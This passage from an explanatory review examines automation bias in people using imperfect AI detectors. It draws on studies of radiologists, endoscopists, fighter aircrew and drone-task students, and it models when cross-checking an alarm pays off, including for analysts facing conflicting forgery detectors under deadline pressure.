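Inexperienced readers also benefit most when the AI is right. The residents in Kim and colleagues' study found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. The two more experienced groups found at least 94% without AI, so it could add little.

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, also found that residents improved more than consultants when using AI. In their study, 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, junior residents caught 61.6% of the cancers instead of 56.9%, and senior residents caught 64.1% instead of 55.4%. Consultants improved from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. No group raised more false alarms with AI. However, everyone read the images without AI first, so some improvement may have come from practice.

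The residents' gains in the aneurysm study did come with more false alarms, probably because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen scans on which the AI was often wrong. The AI in Singapore, by contrast, was more accurate than the residents. In both studies, less experienced readers shifted their judgements further towards the AI's, and whether that helped depended on how accurate the AI was.

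Relying on AI could lead to many unnecessary scans where the target is rare. Kim and colleagues consider an AI that catches 91.2% of aneurysms and wrongly marks 16.5% of healthy people, in a population where 2% have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 people, it would mark 18 of the 20 aneurysms and 162 healthy people. (Kim and colleagues report that 11.3% of the marks would be right, but that is the ratio of right marks to wrong ones. The correct share is about 10%.) The residents recommended a follow-up MRI for nine of the 30 harmless structures without AI and 21 with it. If the same rates held in practice, the AI would help residents find about six more aneurysms per 1,000 people and lead them to order about 65 unnecessary scans.

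### When the AI misses something

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when an AI fails to mark an aneurysm. Many readers in the study assumed that the AI's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about misses. That assumption could lead even experienced readers to overlook an aneurysm that the AI missed.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI but only 39% with it. These were qualified readers, so knowing what cancer looks like did not stop them from missing cancers the AI had not flagged. The study was small, and the researchers had selected cases with many AI errors.

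Expertise may also fade if people stop using it. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months after. There was no comparison group, so a change in patients or the season could explain the fall. If the finding holds up, years of experience would be a poor guide to how well an analyst works without detectors after relying on them for some time.

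### Acting against one's own judgement

People sometimes follow an AI even when their own judgement is right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents rated breast images and chose what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the residents often still gave the right BI-RADS rating. But in 19.4% of those cases, they changed their plan for the patient to match the AI. They gave the wrong rating but chose the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations.

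Fear of blame is one possible reason. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. The most experienced readers in the study did not order more follow-up scans when the AI was wrong, but the experiment carried no risk of a lawsuit.

In an RSNA press release, Dratsch says that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. It might do the opposite if users expect more blame for overruling an AI than for following it. To avoid this, an organisation would have to judge analysts on how well they used the evidence, whether or not they agreed with the AI.

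When detectors disagree, the analyst has to overrule one of them. Missed forgeries and tumours usually attract more blame than false alarms, so a worried analyst would probably side with the detector that raised the alarm. This is an inference from radiologists' comments about a single system.

### Knowing the AI as well as the field

A radiologist can be an expert in mammograms but know little about the AI tools that analyze them, so *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, recorded experience with each separately. A senior radiologist had warned the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust any new system.

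Veterans may therefore resist wrong suggestions only because they resist all suggestions. The mammography experiment does not show whether this is true. Very experienced radiologists did just as well as the others when the suggestion was right, but they could have reached many of those answers without it.

General training in AI does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

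Part of the problem may be a general readiness to take advice when unsure, whether or not it comes from AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Lessons about how AI works would not address this readiness.

Information about a particular system may be more useful. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students use an aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid gave the right direction 87.5% of the time. In an earlier version of the task, people had followed the aid only 71% of the time. They were especially reluctant when it told them to turn left, which broke a navigation rule they had learned. In the new version, the researchers told students that the aid took the rules into account, and the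 students followed it more often and steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid so that it did take the rules into account, so better advice may explain some of the improvement.

In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation gave no benefit. Students also followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more errors. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people need more help with hard problems.

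For an analyst with several detectors, the equivalent information would be what each detector looks for and which files it can't handle. The ship experiment gives some reason to think this information would help more than a general course or a confidence score, but the students in it had only one aid.

### Pilots with conflicting advice

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, tested experts and novices with two sources that always conflicted. They recruited 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators from French fighter squadrons. On each of 64 trials, participants read a description of an enemy target and saw two satellite images of different places, one from a human controller on the ground and the other from an AI drone. Both images fitted the description equally well. A label gave each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%,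 and participants had five seconds to choose.

When the two sources were equally reliable, the operational aircrew chose the human in 71% of trials and the students did so in 60%. The students' preference was not quite statistically significant, and the difference between the groups was not significant either. The researchers had predicted that older, more experienced aircrew would favour the AI.

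The trials with unequal reliability are more revealing. Nothing in the images favored either place, so the best policy was always to choose the source with the higher reliability figure.

| More reliable source | Students who chose it | Operational aircrew who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Human controller | 76% | 89% |
| AI drone | 63% | 72% |

The operational aircrew followed the better source more consistently, whether human or AI. But both groups lost some accuracy by favouring the human when the AI was more reliable.

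Factors other than expertise could also explain this result. The operational aircrew were older, with an average age of 38 compared with 24. They had also worked with human controllers on real missions, so they may have preferred a kind of source they knew. An analyst might similarly favour a detector they had used for years over a better new one, but this experiment can't show that because one of its two sources was always a person.

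The result is fairly encouraging for per-detector displays. Even in five seconds, both groups made use of a reliability figure beside each source.

### What a check costs

Unlike the pilots, who could not investigate the images any further, analysts usually can, and much of the research on workload is about whether people do so. Cross-checking means looking at the raw data before acting on an automated output. For a video analyst, this means examining the video rather than relying on a detector's output to clear or escalate it.

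Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, sets out a rule for deciding when to cross-check. The rule, which Schuler's supervisor Jessie Yang proposed, compares the average payoff from checking an alarm with the payoffs from acting on it unchecked and from ignoring it. Checking is best if the chance that the alarm is right lies between two limits:

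lower limit = cost of a check / (value of catching a target + cost of missing one)

upper limit = 1 − cost of a check / (value of correctly clearing a harmless case + cost of a false alarm)

An alarm below the lower limit is too unlikely to be right to be worth checking, and one above the upper limit is so likely to be right that checking would waste time. The limits move closer together as a check takes more time or effort, and if they cross, checking is never worthwhile. The rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Checking a good forgery may not, so the formula overestimates the value of checking.

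Schuler tested 125 students in a simulated drone mission. On each of 100 ten-second trials, students could earn up to ten points for keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick, and up to five for reporting whether a person appeared in any of four photographs. An automated aid announced whether it had found someone. Students could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs meant leaving the circle to drift.

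Students scored an average of 3.97 fewer points for tracking on trials when they checked than when they didn't. A right answer about the photographs earned at most five points, and a wrong answer carried no penalty. Checking could therefore have raised their average score only if an alarm's chance of being right was both above 79% (3.97/5) and below 21%, which is impossible. Students would have scored best by never checking, and by acting on every alarm if more than half were right and on none otherwise.

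The students moved only partway towards this policy. The table shows how five groups responded to alarms in the first and last quarters of the experiment.

| Alarms that were right | Checked, first quarter | Checked, last quarter | Acted on unchecked, last quarter | Ignored unchecked, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 66% | 59% | 6% | 36% |
| 33% | 63% | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| 46% | 85% | 65% | 29% | 5% |
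| 57% | 65% | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 67% | 65% | 44% | 54% | 2% |

All five groups checked less as they gained experience, but they still checked between 40% and 65% of alarms at the end. Checking less raised total scores but lowered accuracy. In the group with the best alarms, correct responses to alarms fell from 83% to 78%, while the average tracking score for a quarter rose from 144 to 188.

The calculation may overstate how many points each check lost, because students who were worse at tracking may also have checked more. If the true loss was below 2.5 points, checking would have been worthwhile for some alarms. The scoring also penalized misses only lightly. Where a miss could mean a bomb on an aircraft, the lower limit would be close to zero, and checking even very doubtful alarms could be worthwhile.

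Schuler also combined the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. When fewer than about 70% of the alarms were right, people checked them more often than they followed them blindly. Above that level, they more often followed them blindly. The threshold for the aid's silence was about 60%. Both thresholds are rough, because only three studies measured how often people checked alarms and only two measured how often they checked silence.

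### Busy people check less

When people have a heavier workload, each check takes time they need for other tasks. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people supervised a simulated chemical plant with an imperfect alarm. When people had no way to check, they ignored many alarms from a system that was usually wrong. When they could check the raw data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But when the researchers made the other task more demanding, people ignored alarms again.

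*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, cites another study, from 2004, which found that busy people rely on automation more. The two findings are compatible if a heavy workload mainly stops people from checking. They then have to accept or reject the output as it stands, and they tend to accept it if it has usually been right. Schuler's students behaved roughly this way. As they checked less, those with the worst alarms mostly switched to ignoring them, and those with the best alarms switched to following them.

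Pearson and colleagues studied workload and risk when human and automated advice conflict. They asked 126 students (average age 19) to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bomb attacks and enemy territory favoured one route, while an intelligence officer on video recommended another. After choosing, the students rated their workload, the risk and their trust in each source.

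Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, and those who saw more risk trusted the officer more. Neither workload nor perceived risk was significantly linked to the route they chose. The researchers did not vary the workload or the risk, so a student who found the map confusing might have reported both a higher workload and less trust. Each student made only one decision, and the answers to the workload questions were not very consistent with one another.

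In an earlier experiment, Lyons and Stokes did vary the risk, and found that people relied on the automated tool more when the risk was higher. Marchand and colleagues suggest that differences between the participants may explain the different results. Lyons and Stokes tested 40 people from an air base, whose average age was 36, whereas Pearson and colleagues tested undergraduates. But Marchand's own operational aircrew, who were about the same age as the air base group, preferred the human. The evidence doesn't yet show whether higher risk makes people favour automated tools or other people.

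Pearson and colleagues describe the 2002 mid-air collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated system on one aircraft issued an instruction to climb, and the system on the other an instruction to descend. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the other plane's path, told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller while the other crew followed their automated system, so both planes descended and collided. Neither crew had time to work out which source was right.

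### Conflicting detectors and a deadline

None of these experiments varied the time limit or compared experts with novices when two automated detectors disagreed. Marchand and colleagues came closest, but they gave everyone the same five seconds, and one of the sources was human. Any claim about how time pressure or expertise affects an analyst with several detectors is therefore an inference.

The rule for cross-checking shows how a deadline should change an analyst's choices. Suppose the analyst again has detector A and the weaker detector B, and catching a forgery instead of missing it is worth as much as 50 checks. A video is then worth checking only if its chance of being forged is at least 1/50, or 2%. The analyst should therefore check a video that only A flags, which has a 3.3% chance of being forged, but not one that only B flags, which has a 0.4% chance.

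Now suppose a backlog makes the time spent on each check three times as valuable, because each check delays more urgent work. The lower limit rises to 6%, and only the videos that both detectors flag, with a 24% chance of forgery, are still worth checking. The team skips the 819 videos that only A flags and misses the 27 forgeries among them. That may be the right decision, but it is better for an organisation to make it in advance than for each analyst to make it under pressure.

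An analyst who treats the two detectors as interchangeable would do worse. They would estimate a 1.3% chance of forgery whenever only one detector flagged a video. That is below even the first limit, so they would skip videos flagged only by A when they still had time to check them.

Real analysts are unlikely to calculate any of this. If they behave like the people in the workload experiments, they will stop checking when they are busy and fall back on habit. Analysts who have seen many false alarms would then tend to clear a case when the detectors disagree, using the detector that raised no alarm as justification. Analysts used to accurate alarms would tend to escalate it. Either way, the decision would depend more on the detectors' past record than on the video.

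Time pressure could also make people worse at weighing detectors of different quality. People who saw sets of gauges for a fraction of a second gave good and bad ones nearly equal weight, though they may do better with more time. The pilots made good use of a stated reliability in five seconds, so seeing each detector's record on the kind of file in question might partly help a hurried analyst.

Expertise probably helps in two ways, and a deadline would affect them differently. A specialist who examines the material can find evidence that neither detector used, as the neuroradiologists did when they dismissed a marked vessel loop. This takes time, though not always much. The neuroradiologists averaged two minutes per scan with the AI's help. A specialist with no time to look can still use what they know about the detectors, such as that one fails on screenshots. Under the same time pressure,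 someone who knows the field but not the detectors would lose most of their advantage over a novice.
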